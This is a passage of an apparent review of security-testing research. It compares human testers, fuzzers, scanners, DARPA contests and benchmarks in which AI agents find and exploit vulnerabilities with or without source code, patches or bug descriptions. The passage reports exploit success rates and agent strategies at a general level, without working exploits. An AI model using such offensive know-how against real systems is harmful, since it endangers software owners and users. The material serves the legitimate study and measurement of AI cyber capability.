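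The hourly rates are based on twelve teams per method, because Elder and colleagues removed one extreme result for each method from the original thirteen. For example, one team reported spending 32 minutes on the static analysis assignment, while the next-fastest team needed seven and a half hours. Among the remaining teams, exploratory testing was faster than every other method by more than chance would easily explain. Static analysis was also faster than systematic testing and the scanners, but the data showed no clear difference between those two.

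These statistical tests cover variation between student teams on one program, so they cannot show whether the ranking would hold on another. Elder and colleagues estimate that a statistical comparison of the number of bugs found would require at least 10 to 20 more applications, which they considered impractical. Data collection for OpenMRS alone had taken four graduate students a combined 11 months of full-time and 20 months of part-time work, on top of the students' coursework.

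Equipment also limited the results. One scanner crashed if the researchers gave it more than about six web requests to start from. They had to split its work into seven runs, some of which took up to three days, and could cover only six of the systematic test cases. To keep the inputs alike, they gave the other scanner the same six, although it could also crawl the site for more pages. The scanners found 23 bugs in total, and might have found more on machines with more memory and processing power.

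The earlier experiments are even more vulnerable to individual differences. Austin used one scanner and one static tool, so a weakness in either product would look like a weakness in its method. One person did the exploratory testing on Tolven, and another did it on PatientOS. Austin suggests that a small group may do better than someone working alone because its members can exchange ideas. There were too few testers to separate the effect of group size from the effects of individual skill or the security of the programs.

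How testers organise their work can also change what they find. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* describes a human study of teams with varying skill. It found evidence that teams were more effective with a breadth-first approach, in which people do just enough work on many targets to let automated tools analyse them before spending more time on any one. Two groups with the same tools and hours could therefore get different results if one moved on sooner from unpromising targets.

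### What professional testers recommend

Limited time helps explain why the professionals Happe and Cito interviewed favour white-box work. By their account, a typical penetration test takes one or two people five to ten days, and a simpler vulnerability assessment takes one person two to four days. Every day spent working out how the target is built leaves less time to look for flaws.

Much of the help they described is far less than a complete copy of the source code. Customers often say which technologies a web application uses, so testers can skip attacks that could not work. Customers may also switch off firewalls or request limits. For tests of an internal network, they may provide a computer that the tester can treat as already compromised, on the assumption that some attacker would eventually compromise one.

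Extra information makes a test more efficient when the customer wants a list of flaws, but it can defeat the purpose when the customer wants to know how a real attack would unfold. In a red-team exercise, for example, a team secretly imitates an attacker for 30 days or more to see whether it can reach a goal and whether the defenders respond. Red teams almost always work black-box, because help from the target's staff would spoil the exercise.

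The interviews cannot show how many more bugs white-box access would reveal, because nobody in the study tested the same program with and without the code. The professionals could report only what they had noticed in their own work. Happe and Cito warn that testers may keep finding flaws in the areas they usually examine while missing many others elsewhere. A tester with that habit could mistakenly believe that their coverage was good.

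The sample was also narrow. The participants worked in or around Central Europe, and the researchers recruited many of them through security companies, conferences and referrals from earlier interviewees. All had at least four years of experience in IT security, so they may be able to make good use of a design document or source code that would overwhelm a beginner.

The experiments do not show how much access to code or documents helps human testers. Elder and colleagues considered it infeasible for people to read all of OpenMRS, so their manual testers worked without the source, and only the static tools used it. The professionals mostly recommended something in between, in which a person tests the running system and consults the code or documents when they help. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to have comparable testers work on the same program for the same amount of time,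 and give the code or documents only to a randomly chosen group.

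## Studies of fuzzers, scanners and automated hacking contests

Researchers can run an automated tool on the same program many times and change one condition at a time, which is far cheaper than recruiting comparable groups of people. No study in this section directly compares one tool's results with and without source code, but several vary part of what source code offers, such as feedback from inside the program or a list of a website's pages.

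### What source code gives a fuzzer

A fuzzer starts from one or more sample inputs, known as seeds. It picks a seed, changes it at random, runs the target program on the result and records what happens. If the program does something new, the fuzzer keeps the changed input as another seed.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) classifies fuzzers by what they observe during a run. A black-box fuzzer detects only whether the program crashed. A grey-box fuzzer also records which branches the program took, and a white-box fuzzer analyzes the code itself. These labels have a different meaning than in penetration testing, since someone running a grey-box fuzzer often has the full source code.

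With the source, a fuzzer can use compile-time instrumentation, in which the compiler inserts instructions that record each branch as the program runs. Without the source, a fuzzer can get similar feedback by running the binary in an emulator, which translates the machine instructions as it goes and slows the program down. Emulation can also distort the results. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, found at least one paper that counted the emulator's translated blocks as the program's own and so overstated how much code the fuzzer had reached.

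Compilers can insert sanitizers in the same way. A program that reads past the end of an array often keeps running, because it crashes only if it touches memory that the operating system has not assigned to it. AddressSanitizer reports many such errors immediately, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches others, such as some arithmetic overflows. The same input can therefore reveal a bug in one build but not in another. Comparing a fuzzer that has source with one that doesn't mixes differences in speed, guidance and bug detection.

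Klees and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of guidance by switching off branch feedback in AFL, a widely used grey-box fuzzer, which in effect made it black-box. They ran both versions on FFmpeg, a program that processes video. Starting from an empty file, the black-box version found a median of 0 crashes in 24 hours and normal AFL found 382.5. When the starting file was a small valid video, the black-box version found 5,000 and normal AFL found 102. Feedback and starting file therefore interacted, since feedback looked essential with the empty file and harmful with the video. However, the 5,000 may include many duplicates, because AFL uses the branch record to identify repeated crashes.

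### How starting files, time and luck change the winner

Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers published between 2012 and 2018 that proposed better ways to fuzz, and found problems in every evaluation. To learn whether the problems mattered, they spent more than 50,000 hours of processor time comparing AFL with AFLFast, a newer variant, on five programs. They generally ran each fuzzer at least 30 times for 24 hours. The table gives the median number of crashes in nm, a tool that lists the contents of compiled files:

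| Starting files | Time | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 24 hours | 448 | 1,239 |
| One small compiled program | 24 hours | 23 | 24 |
| Three sampled files | 6 hours | 0 | 4 |
| Three sampled files | 24 hours | 14 | 8 |

Tests using only the empty file would suggest that AFLFast was almost three times as good as AFL, as its inventors' own evaluation had suggested. With one small compiled program, the two fuzzers were statistically indistinguishable. With three sampled files, AFLFast led after 6 hours and AFL led after 24, and neither lead was likely to be due to chance. Eleven of the 32 papers used time limits of around five or six hours or less.

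Seeds are part of the information a fuzzer is given, because a valid file shows what input the target accepts. The choice of seeds can also favour one fuzzer over another. In *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, Wolff and colleagues (2022) estimated that AFL would move up the rankings and LibFuzzer would move down if a benchmark had larger programs, or seeds that already reached more of the code.

Fuzzing results also vary by chance from run to run. Seventeen of the 32 papers didn't report how many times each fuzzer was run, and Klees and colleagues infer that it was once. One run of AFL on nm found just over 1,200 crashes, while one run of AFLFast found about 800. Comparing only those two runs would have favored AFL, although AFLFast had the higher median with the empty file. Even after 30 runs each on gif2png, an image converter, the difference between AFLFast's median of 51 crashes and AFL's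 median of 39 could have been due to chance.

### Crashes, coverage and bugs

All these comparisons count crashes, and many crashes can come from one bug. AFL treats a crash as new if the program took a different combination of branches on the way to it. To test that rule, Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 inputs that it counted as unique crashes in cxxfilt, a tool that decodes names in compiled programs. They built 812 later versions of the software and checked which version stopped each input from crashing it. The crashes came from nine bugs, apart from about a hundred inputs that still crashed the latest version or that they could not explain.

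Counting bugs instead of crashes changed the comparison between the fuzzers. AFLFast found far more crashes in cxxfilt than AFL, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. It found only slightly more bugs, and that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gaps in the nm table might also shrink if someone counted bugs. Elder and colleagues had a similar problem with scanner alarms.

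Another common method groups crashes by the last few functions the program had called. It did much better but still split crashes from the nine bugs into 595 groups. About 16% of the groups also contained crashes from more than one bug, so a researcher who kept one crash per group could have thrown away the only evidence of a rare bug.

Many researchers measure coverage, the amount of code a fuzzer reaches, instead of counting bugs. Coverage is a convenient substitute because a fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code it never runs, and coverage can be measured even when nobody finds a bug. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran 10 fuzzers for 23 hours on 24 programs and found that coverage was very strongly correlated with the number of bugs found.

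Even when coverage correlates strongly with bugs found, closely matched fuzzers can rank differently on the two measures. Böhme and colleagues therefore also compared the two rankings and found no strong agreement. Results after one hour did not agree strongly with results after 23 hours either. Coverage can show that a fuzzer is making progress, but it is weak evidence that one good fuzzer finds more bugs than another.

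### Scanners with and without a login

Web scanners discover pages by following links, and they can't find flaws on pages they never reach, however good their attacks are. For *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (2010), Doupé, Cova and Vigna built a photo-sharing site with 16 vulnerabilities and ran 11 scanners on it with increasing amounts of help.

The scanners made 33 correct detections out of a possible 176 when they had only the site's address, 38 when they also had a username and password, and 50 when a person first browsed to each vulnerable page while the scanner recorded the visits. Doupé and colleagues list only the least help each scanner needed to find a flaw, so these totals assume that extra help never makes a scanner miss something it found before, although later work shows that it sometimes does.

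Giving the scanners a password led to five more detections, but all were of flaws that anyone could reach without logging in. Four of the five detections were in the login form itself, so setting up the login may simply have pointed the scanners to that form. Six flaws were in parts of the site that required a login, and no scanner found any of them until a person had guided it through the site.

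Guided browsing also changed the ranking. AppScan found five flaws when given only the site's address and no more with extra help. N-Stalker found three from the address alone but six after a person had visited the pages. Across all conditions, the scanners together found only eight of the 16 flaws, while a group of students with average security skills found 15. *State of the Art* (Bau, Bursztein and colleagues, 2010) tested eight scanners and found that they detected different vulnerabilities, so the mix of flaws in a test can also affect which scanner ranks highest.

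Rennhard, Esposito and colleagues, in *Improving the Effectiveness of Web Application Vulnerability Scanning*, gave scanners one specific benefit of source access. They extracted page addresses and parameters from the source code of seven deliberately insecure applications and passed them to the scanners, which otherwise worked from outside. They also built a tool that kept the scanners logged in. Four scanners together produced these totals, after the removal of duplicates:

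| Help given | Distinct reports | Medium severity or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Home address only | 1,072 | 358 |
| Login | 1,268 | 427 |
| Page addresses from the source code | 1,715 | 612 |
| Both | 1,659 | 634 |

Giving the scanners page addresses helped much more than giving them a login. The two together produced fewer reports than the addresses alone, but slightly more serious ones. These reports are unchecked and probably include false alarms. However, Rennhard and colleagues checked two important types of flaw more closely and found that detection improved by 167% on average, with no rise in the share of false alarms.

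Giving the scanners addresses from the source code also reversed the ranking of two of them. With only the home page's address, OWASP ZAP made 151 higher-severity reports and Skipfish made 108. With the addresses from the source code, Skipfish made 236 and ZAP made 189. The scanners assign severity differently, so these counts don't establish which is better.

Network scanners look for known vulnerabilities across many machines. A scanner with credentials can log in to a machine and read its software versions, while one without them must guess from the machine's replies. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011), in *A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning*, ran seven scanners on a network of 28 machines, with and without credentials. They concluded that a scanner is useful if credentials are available, but that people still have to supplement it. The scanners were more accurate on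 Windows than on Linux, so a score also depends on the mix of machines in the network.

### Two DARPA contests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run two contests for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities with no human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, the systems received only binaries. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025, they received source code, and in many tasks also a recent change to the code that might have introduced a bug. The pair looks like a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers vary the condition of interest. But far more than source access changed between the contests:

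| | 2016 contest | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Binaries | Source code, plus a code change in 32 of 48 scored tasks |
| Targets | Simplified programs on a purpose-built system | Real open-source projects of up to 4.9 million lines |
| Goal | Find, exploit and patch flaws | Trigger and patch flaws, judge other tools' reports |
| Language models | Not available | $50,000 in credits per team |

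*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report on its 2025 system, describes the earlier contest as a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture. Fuzzers and computers also improved in the nine years between the two contests. In 2025 the organisers supplied fuzzing harnesses, which are small programs that pass a fuzzer's input to the part of the software under test. They did not score five projects that lacked harnesses.

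The final scores can't be used to measure the effect of source access because the 2016 and 2025 contests awarded points differently. In 2016, finalists earned points by attacking one another's programs and defending their own, and ForAllSecure's Mayhem system won. In 2025, seven finalists worked for about 143 hours, and Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits.

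Conventional tools may not offer a fairer comparison. Klees and colleagues cite an experiment on 126 programs from the 2016 contest in which AFL found 68 bugs in 24 hours, while angr, which analyses code to work out suitable inputs, found 16. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel for the 2025 contest and found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities.

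Source code may still have made a difference. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is bugs per program and the other is the share of planted bugs found. The later fuzzers had harnesses and sanitizers but faced much larger programs, which could have offset a large benefit from source access. The programming language also mattered, as the 2025 fuzzers found 30 of 40 bugs in C projects but only 4 of 23 in Java.

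Comparing full-scan and code-change tasks within the 2025 final avoids many of these problems, because the teams, budgets and tools were the same for every task. In a full-scan task, the bug could be anywhere in the project. In a code-change task, the systems also saw the recent change, which was between 163 and 1,407 lines long when it contained a planted bug. The finalists found 22 planted bugs that ordinary fuzzing had missed. Of these, 15 were in code-change tasks, which held only 30 of the 63 bugs.

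Zhang and colleagues credit language models for this success with code changes. Two teams used conventional fuzzers designed to target particular lines of code, and neither found a bug in these tasks that teams without such fuzzers had missed. But the code-change and full-scan tasks contained different bugs. The nine bugs in shadowsocks and systemd were all in full-scan tasks, and the organisers had made most of them easy for fuzzers to find in order to test patching. That left language models fewer chances to improve on fuzzing in full scans. A cleaner test would give systems the same bug with and without the code change.

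Even the 2025 ranking is a poor measure of who was best at finding bugs. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether the systems kept running. One task, based on the network tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably contributed to the failure of the second- and third-place systems. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for triggering bugs but finished sixth, largely because a software error made it lose most of its points for patches. Theori would have come second without a penalty for inaccurate submissions.

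The teams also lost genuine finds because of their own success checks. One bug in systemd caused a crash only when the program ran a second time. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that ran it only once discarded a valid answer. Another bug, an arithmetic overflow in the video decoder dav1d, needed UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the bug correctly.

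### The field's rules and how well researchers follow them

Klees and colleagues recommended many runs with a statistical test, at least 24 hours per run, several documented sets of seeds, and known bugs as the main measure of success. They also suggested including an empty seed, but *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) reports that 7 of 42 test programs could not process an empty file and failed AFL's initial checks. Böhme and colleagues later proposed testing at least ten representative programs, with at least ten runs of 12 hours on each, and preferably doubling all three figures.

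Schloegel and colleagues checked how far researchers had followed such advice. They randomly sampled 150 papers from 289 that leading conferences published between 2018 and 2023.

| Rule | Practice in the 150 papers |
|---|---|
| Run each fuzzer many times | 55% used fewer than 10 runs in at least one experiment |
| Test whether differences could be chance | 63% used no statistical test |
| Run for at least 24 hours | 56% ran at least one experiment for 24 hours; 27% used less than 23 hours |
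| Give every fuzzer equal computing resources | 74% did, 5% did not, and 15% gave too little detail to tell |
| State the starting files | 50% did not disclose which files they used |
| Use known bugs | 61% used no standard benchmark, though some tested known bugs in other ways |

Practice had improved in some respects since the 2018 review, in which 10 of 32 papers (31%) had run an experiment for 24 hours and none had tested statistically whether its new fuzzer beat the old one. The two reviews selected papers differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

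Some researchers used the statistical test with too few runs for it to be useful. The usual one, the Mann-Whitney test, depends only on the order of the results. Three runs each of two fuzzers can fall in 20 different orders, and in two of those, one fuzzer wins every comparison. Even a perfect result would therefore occur 10% of the time by chance, so three runs each can never meet the customary 5% threshold. Among the 150 papers, 22 used this test with five runs or fewer.

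Comparisons that give each fuzzer equal running time can also involve unequal effort. In four papers, the new fuzzer had extra time to analyse the program or prepare its seeds before the timed run began. Schloegel and colleagues could not check whether researchers had spent more time tuning their own fuzzers than the competing ones.

Schloegel and colleagues tried to reproduce claims from eight papers and could not fully confirm any paper's results. FuzzJIT, a fuzzer for the engines that run JavaScript, had reportedly covered 16% to 33% more code than Fuzzilli. In the repeat experiment, it covered 2% to 12% less. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli. FishFuzz's advantage came largely from how its developers measured coverage. They used a build that also counted code inside the sanitizer, which only FishFuzz targeted. On one program,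 its lead fell from 8.44% to 1.69% with a neutral build.

Many papers also offered newly discovered bugs as evidence, usually by counting CVEs, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities. Schloegel and colleagues examined 339 CVEs from 35 papers and found that developers had fixed or acknowledged only 43%. Another 26% were still sealed, so outsiders could not check them. Developers had ignored 20%, and 11% were invalid. In one paper, six CVEs referred to a single bug, which the software's maintainers had never acknowledged.

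## Experiments that give or withhold source code from AI agents

The studies of people, fuzzers and scanners never changed source access alone. Two experiments with AI agents, David and Gervais's and *MobileCybench*, came much closer by running the same agents on the same targets with and without source code. Source access raised the success rate by 34 percentage points in David and Gervais's experiment but by only 4 points in *MobileCybench*. In *CYBERBINGYM*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) withheld the source from every agent and varied what else the agents received, including the patched version of the program.

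### Twenty small services

David and Gervais's 20 services have between 15 and 44 lines of code each. Ten are Python websites, and ten are network services written in C. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2) attacked every service in five arrangements of agents, for a total of 300 runs with the source code and 300 without.

The agents found and proved the vulnerability in 67.0% of runs with source and 32.7% of runs without. Source access raised the success rate on 14 of the 20 services and lowered it on none. Agents succeeded in every run on two of the other six services and in no run on the remaining four, with or without source.

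David and Gervais's results for each service show that the gain was larger for the C programs:

| Services | Without source | With source | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python websites | 60.7% | 88.0% | 27.3 points |
| C network services | 4.7% | 46.0% | 41.3 points |

Agents without source had only a network address, so they could not examine the C programs even in compiled form. One of those programs has a privileged password written into its code. Agents with the source exploited it in 11 of 15 runs, while agents without it never did, since they would have had to guess the password. But with or without the source, agents broke into a website with an SQL injection flaw in its login form every time, because anyone can test a login form by typing into it.

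The size of the gain also depends on what counts as success. If naming the right class of vulnerability is enough, agents with source succeeded in 83.3% of runs. The rate without source stays at 32.7%, because every agent that named the right class also proved the flaw. The gap therefore widens from 34 to 51 points. With source, agents named the right class but failed to prove the flaw in 49 runs, all on the four C services that no agent ever exploited. The flaws in those services include a memory overflow and a bug that depends on precise timing.

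The five arrangements gained different amounts from source access:

| Arrangement | Without source | With source | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 33.3% | 68.3% | 35.0 points |
| Three independent agents, best result counts | 53.3% | 75.0% | 21.7 points |
| Three agents that vote on which flaw to test | 25.0% | 66.7% | 41.7 points |
| A planner that has a specialist test one idea | 20.0% | 53.3% | 33.3 points |
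| Two branches that each test one idea | 31.7% | 71.7% | 40.0 points |

The three independent agents lead the single agent by 20.0 points without source and by 6.7 points with it. Most of that drop may be a ceiling effect, because under both conditions the extra agents closed about three-fifths of the gap between the single agent's score and the highest score within reach. With source, no agent proved the flaw in four of the 20 services, which limited scores to about 80%. The single agent fell 11.7 points short of that limit, and using three agents closed 57% of the gap. Without source, no agent proved the flaw in seven services, which limited scores to about 65%. The single agent fell 31.7 points short, and using three agents closed 63% of the gap.

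The single agent also ranked above the two-branch arrangement by one run out of 60 when agents had no source code, and below it by two runs out of 60 when they did. Chance could easily have produced this reversal.

Across runs with and without source code, Kimi K2 succeeded 52.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 50.0% and Claude Opus 4 47.5%. These combined rates do not show whether some models gained more from the source code than others.

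### Thirteen Android apps

*MobileCybench* tested agents on 13 real open-source Android apps. Android phones install apps from APK files, which contain compiled code. Agents without source received an obfuscated APK, in which meaningless labels replace most of the names that programmers gave to parts of the code. Agents in the other group also received the app's source code. Both groups had decompilers, which turn compiled code back into something resembling source code.

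In half of the tasks, the agent had to write a malicious app that would run on the victim's phone. In the other half, it was given a low-privilege account and had to write a script that harmed other users through the app's server. Each run lasted up to two hours and allowed one submission. The researchers replayed the submission on a fresh system and ran hidden checks, for example on whether the victim's recorded location had changed.

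Five agents attempted each combination of app and attack twice, and an agent's result counted as a success if either attempt worked. One app has no server, which leaves 125 combinations of agent, app and attack for each kind of access. Agents succeeded in 36 (28.8%) without source code and 41 (32.8%) with it.

Even that small rise nearly disappears if we count single attempts. The run-by-run records show that 61 of 250 attempts (24.4%) succeeded without source and 63 of 250 (25.2%) succeeded with it, though the successes with source were spread over more combinations.

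| Model | Combinations, without source | Combinations, with source | Attempts, without source | Attempts, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 of 25 (32%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 9 of 25 (36%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 15 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 of 25 (28%) | 7 of 25 (28%) | 11 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
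| Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 25 (32%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 14 of 50 | 12 of 50 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 tie at 32% without source, but GPT-5.5 leads 40% to 32% with it, so the comparison depends on which condition is tested. This is weak evidence that source access helps GPT-5.5 more than Opus 5, because the lead comes from two of 25 combinations and GPT-5.5 had the same number of successful attempts with and without source. Safety refusals also interrupted many of Opus 5's runs, so its scores may understate its ability in both conditions.

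The choice of apps mattered more than source access. Resampling the 13 apps gave a 95% interval of 14.4% to 46.2% for the success rate without source.

The two groups also differed in more than source code. Agents with source had open internet access and an unobfuscated APK, while a proxy blocked most of the internet for the others. Two of the additional successes with source involved the same flaw, public since 2023, in the file-sharing service ownCloud. In one of those runs GPT-5.6-Sol read the public advisory, and in the other Opus 5 mentioned the flaw's public identifier. These advantages should have widened the gap, so the effect of source code alone could be even smaller than 4 points.

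### More bugs from almost the same number of successes

Source access had a larger effect on the number of distinct vulnerabilities found. The Android agents found 12 without source and 17 with it. They found ten under both conditions, seven only with source and two only without it.

An agent needed only one flaw to succeed, so the number of bugs could rise faster than the number of successes. Three easy bugs, two in the article-saving app wallabag and one in the audiobook app Audiobookshelf, account for 57 of the 124 successful attempts. In 42 of the 44 combinations where both attempts succeeded and the researchers could identify the flaws, the agent exploited the same flaw or flaws both times.

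Some of the extra bugs found with source may be due to luck. Both bugs found only without source were found by just one agent each, as were five of the seven found only with it. If each of the nine had been equally likely to turn up under either condition, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 18% of the time. One of the seven was the publicly known ownCloud flaw.

The benefit of source code shows more clearly in cost. According to the spending records in *MobileCybench*, the average run cost $17.00 without source and $10.89 with it, and all five models cost less to run with source. Dividing total spending by the number of successful attempts gives about $70 per success without source and $43 with it.

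The success rate does not reflect this saving. Each run ended after one submission, so an agent that finished early could not use the remaining time to look for a second flaw. Half of all runs took 37 minutes or less of the two hours allowed. If the researchers had given both groups the same amount of money and let them keep starting new runs, the group with source could have had about 60% more successes, assuming that later runs worked as often as earlier ones. Many of those successes would probably have been repeat exploits of the same few bugs.

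### Stripped binaries with and without the patch

CyberBinGym contains 100 known memory flaws from 53 open-source projects. Agents receive stripped binaries, which lack function names and debugging information. They normally get both the vulnerable program and its patched version, as an attacker would after a vendor releases an update.

Wijayadi and colleagues measured how often agents recovered vulnerabilities and how often they exploited them. As in CyberGym, an agent recovers a vulnerability if its input makes the old version fail but not the patched one. It exploits the target if it breaks into a running copy and retrieves a flag. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 recovered 88 of the 100 vulnerabilities and exploited 20 targets. Claude Code with Opus 5 recovered 85 and exploited 6, while Kimi Code with Kimi K3 recovered 64 and exploited none. The agents could therefore recover most of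 these vulnerabilities without source code when they had two compiled versions to compare.

The researchers ran Codex on 20 tasks with and without the patched binary to measure how much the patch helped. They also tested, on 50 tasks, whether a text description of the vulnerability helped agents that already had both binaries.

| Agent and tasks | Information | Recovered | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
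| Codex, 20 tasks | Vulnerable binary only | 11 (55%) | 2 (10%) |
| Codex, 20 tasks | Both binaries | 18 (90%) | 5 (25%) |
| Codex, 50 tasks | Both binaries | 45 (90%) | 12 (24%) |
| Codex, 50 tasks | Both binaries and a description | 43 (86%) | 10 (20%) |
| Kimi Code, 50 tasks | Both binaries | 32 (64%) | 0 |
| Kimi Code, 50 tasks | Both binaries and a description | 35 (70%) | 1 (2%) |

The patch can show an agent where to look. In one task, the updated program recalculated a memory address after moving some data, and Codex realised that the old version would keep using the outdated address. When Codex had only the vulnerable binary, it never got past a broad search of the program. Wijayadi and colleagues had Codex examine the logs of all 26 successful exploits in the main test. In 17 of them, differences between the two versions pointed directly to the flaw that the agent exploited.

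The patched binary also lets an agent run nearly the same check as the scorer before submitting. Without it, an agent might submit a different bug that is in both the patched and unpatched versions, and this kind of check would reject it. Part of the rise in recovery from 55% to 90% may therefore come from knowing which bug counts rather than from finding bugs better.

With 20 tasks, the rise in exploitation from two to five could easily be luck. Even if the patch never made an agent fail a task it would otherwise have solved, a gain of three tasks would occur by chance about 25% of the time in a two-sided test. The gain of seven recoveries is stronger evidence, since it would occur by chance between 2% and 7% of the time, depending on how many tasks changed in the opposite direction.

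Codex's results also varied a great deal from run to run. In another test, Wijayadi and colleagues ran it three times on each of 20 tasks. On average, a single run recovered 68.3% of the vulnerabilities and exploited 11.7% of the targets. If those tasks were about as hard as the ones in the patch comparison, 90% and 25% were unusually good results for one run, and the patch may help less than it appears to in the table.

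The description had no clear effect. Codex did slightly worse with it and Kimi Code slightly better, but both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. The two binaries may already have revealed much of what the description contained. The description appeared to help in individual cases. In one task, it named an old decompression routine, and Kimi Code built a working exploit in about 2.6 hours for $9.39. Without the description, Kimi Code spent 10.7 hours and $56.30 on other ideas and never triggered the bug. A description might help more often if the agent had only the vulnerable binary, but these tests did not include that setup.

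### Why the gain is 34 points in one study and 4 in another

Agents without source had much more information in *MobileCybench*, where they had the compiled Android app and could decompile it, than in David and Gervais's study, where they had only a network address. Obfuscation removes most of the helpful names but leaves much of the program's logic readable.

If decompiled code is a good substitute for source, source access should help least with flaws in the app on the phone, because the APK contains that code. It should help more with attacks through the server, whose code is not in the APK. The results fit this pattern. With source, successes with a malicious app rose from 26 to 27 out of 65, and successes against servers rose from 10 to 14 out of 60. But two of the four extra server successes used the known ownCloud flaw, and agents with source could also look up public server code online.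 The data are too limited to confirm the explanation.

Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, gave agents decompilers but no source code and asked them to find vulnerable functions in Windows services. With the two strongest models, the agents found between 49 and 64 of the 64 known vulnerable functions, depending on the agent and its tools. With the weakest model, an agent that had the full set of tools found 42. These figures are generous because Lee and colleagues counted the best of three runs on each target and built the list of vulnerable functions partly from what the same agents had found. The agents also had Microsoft's public debugging symbols, which restore many function names. The study shows that agents can do well with decompiled code, but it didn't test how much better they would do with the source.

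Another part of the difference comes from targets on which agents always or never succeeded, with or without source. In the Android experiment, no agent ever succeeded on 12 of the 25 pairs of app and attack, and all five agents succeeded on three with or without source. On the other ten pairs, success rose from 42% without source to 52% with it. If we also drop the six services on which David and Gervais's agents always or never succeeded, success on the rest rises from 32% without source to 81% with it. Removing targets that showed no change makes both gains larger, but 10 points is still far below 49, so these targets cannot account for most of the difference between the studies.

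The number of flaws per target also matters. Each of David and Gervais's services has one main flaw, so an agent is more likely to score if the source helps it understand that flaw. An Android app may have several. If an agent can already exploit an easy one without the source, finding a harder one with the source adds nothing to its score. The rise from 12 to 17 distinct bugs fits this explanation, though chance may account for some of the rise.

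Source access may also help agents recognise flaws more than it helps them build working attacks. In 317 of the 500 Android runs, the agent submitted an attack but the researchers' checks detected no effect. Some of those agents may have identified a real flaw and failed to exploit it, as happened in 49 of David and Gervais's runs with source. If this happened more often to agents with source than to those without, a score based only on working attacks would understate the benefit of source access. Researchers could test this by reading the failed submissions and counting how many describe a real flaw.

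The targets also differ greatly in size. An agent can read an entire 44-line program at once, but the Android apps range from 3.5 to 99 megabytes, so an agent with the source still has to decide where to look. David and Gervais also ran a pilot with the two larger programs they had built, but two programs are too few to show how the benefit of source access changes with size.

All 13 Android apps are open source, so the models may have been trained on their code. In at least 15 of the 61 successful attempts without source, the agent tried to look up public code online, and the proxy blocked it every time. David and Gervais wrote their own services, so their agents' models were less likely to have been trained on the code. The Android experiment also used newer models, which may be better at reading decompiled code. The two experiments had no models in common, so the results cannot separate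 these possibilities.

A direct test of the decompiler explanation would need three conditions on the same targets: a network address alone, the address with the compiled program, and the address with the source code. David and Gervais's ten C services would suit this test, since the agents would need only the compiled files as new material. If success rose from 4.7% to nearly 46% with the compiled files alone, most of the benefit on those services would come from having any readable form of the program. If it stayed near 4.7%, most of the benefit would come from the source code itself.

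## Experiments that tell AI agents more or less about the bug

An agent that has a program's source code may still know nothing about the bug it is supposed to find. Testers can tell it what kind of bug to look for, where it is or how developers fixed it. In experiments that vary these hints on the same targets, a short description of the bug has usually raised scores, in one case more than tenfold.

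### From "find anything" to "here is the patch"

Without a hint, an agent has to search the whole program. The projects in CyberGym have a median of 387,491 lines of code and 1,117 files. An agent given the class of weakness knows what to look for but not where. A description of the bug may also name the function and the cause. A crash report lists the functions, source files and line numbers involved in the crash. A patch shows the lines that developers changed to fix the bug, a median of seven in CyberGym.

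One CyberGym task shows how much a description can reveal. GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program, has about two million lines of code. Wang and colleagues told the agent that the program's ReadMNGImage function failed to check that one part of an image file was at least five bytes long. The agent searched for the function's name, read the code around it and built a small file in which that part was empty. The file didn't crash the program until the agent added one byte.

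The agent still had to learn the file format and build an input that reached the flaw. A location hint should help most with bugs that are hard to find but easy to trigger, and least with bugs that are hard to trigger even when the agent knows where they are.

### Early tests with public descriptions

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 known flaws in open-source software, including WordPress plugins and Python packages. They gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 up to five attempts at each. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when given the public description of the flaw, but only one (7%) without it.

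That drop is too large to be luck, but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide. They run from about 60% to 98% with the description and from about 0% to 32% without it. The 87% success rate also depends on allowing five attempts. A single attempt with the description worked only 40% of the time.

Without the description, Fang and colleagues' agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. They concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them, but if finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited most of the five. The descriptions may also have helped the agent work out how to attack. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models scored zero even with the descriptions, so the experiment could not show how much a description matters to weaker models.

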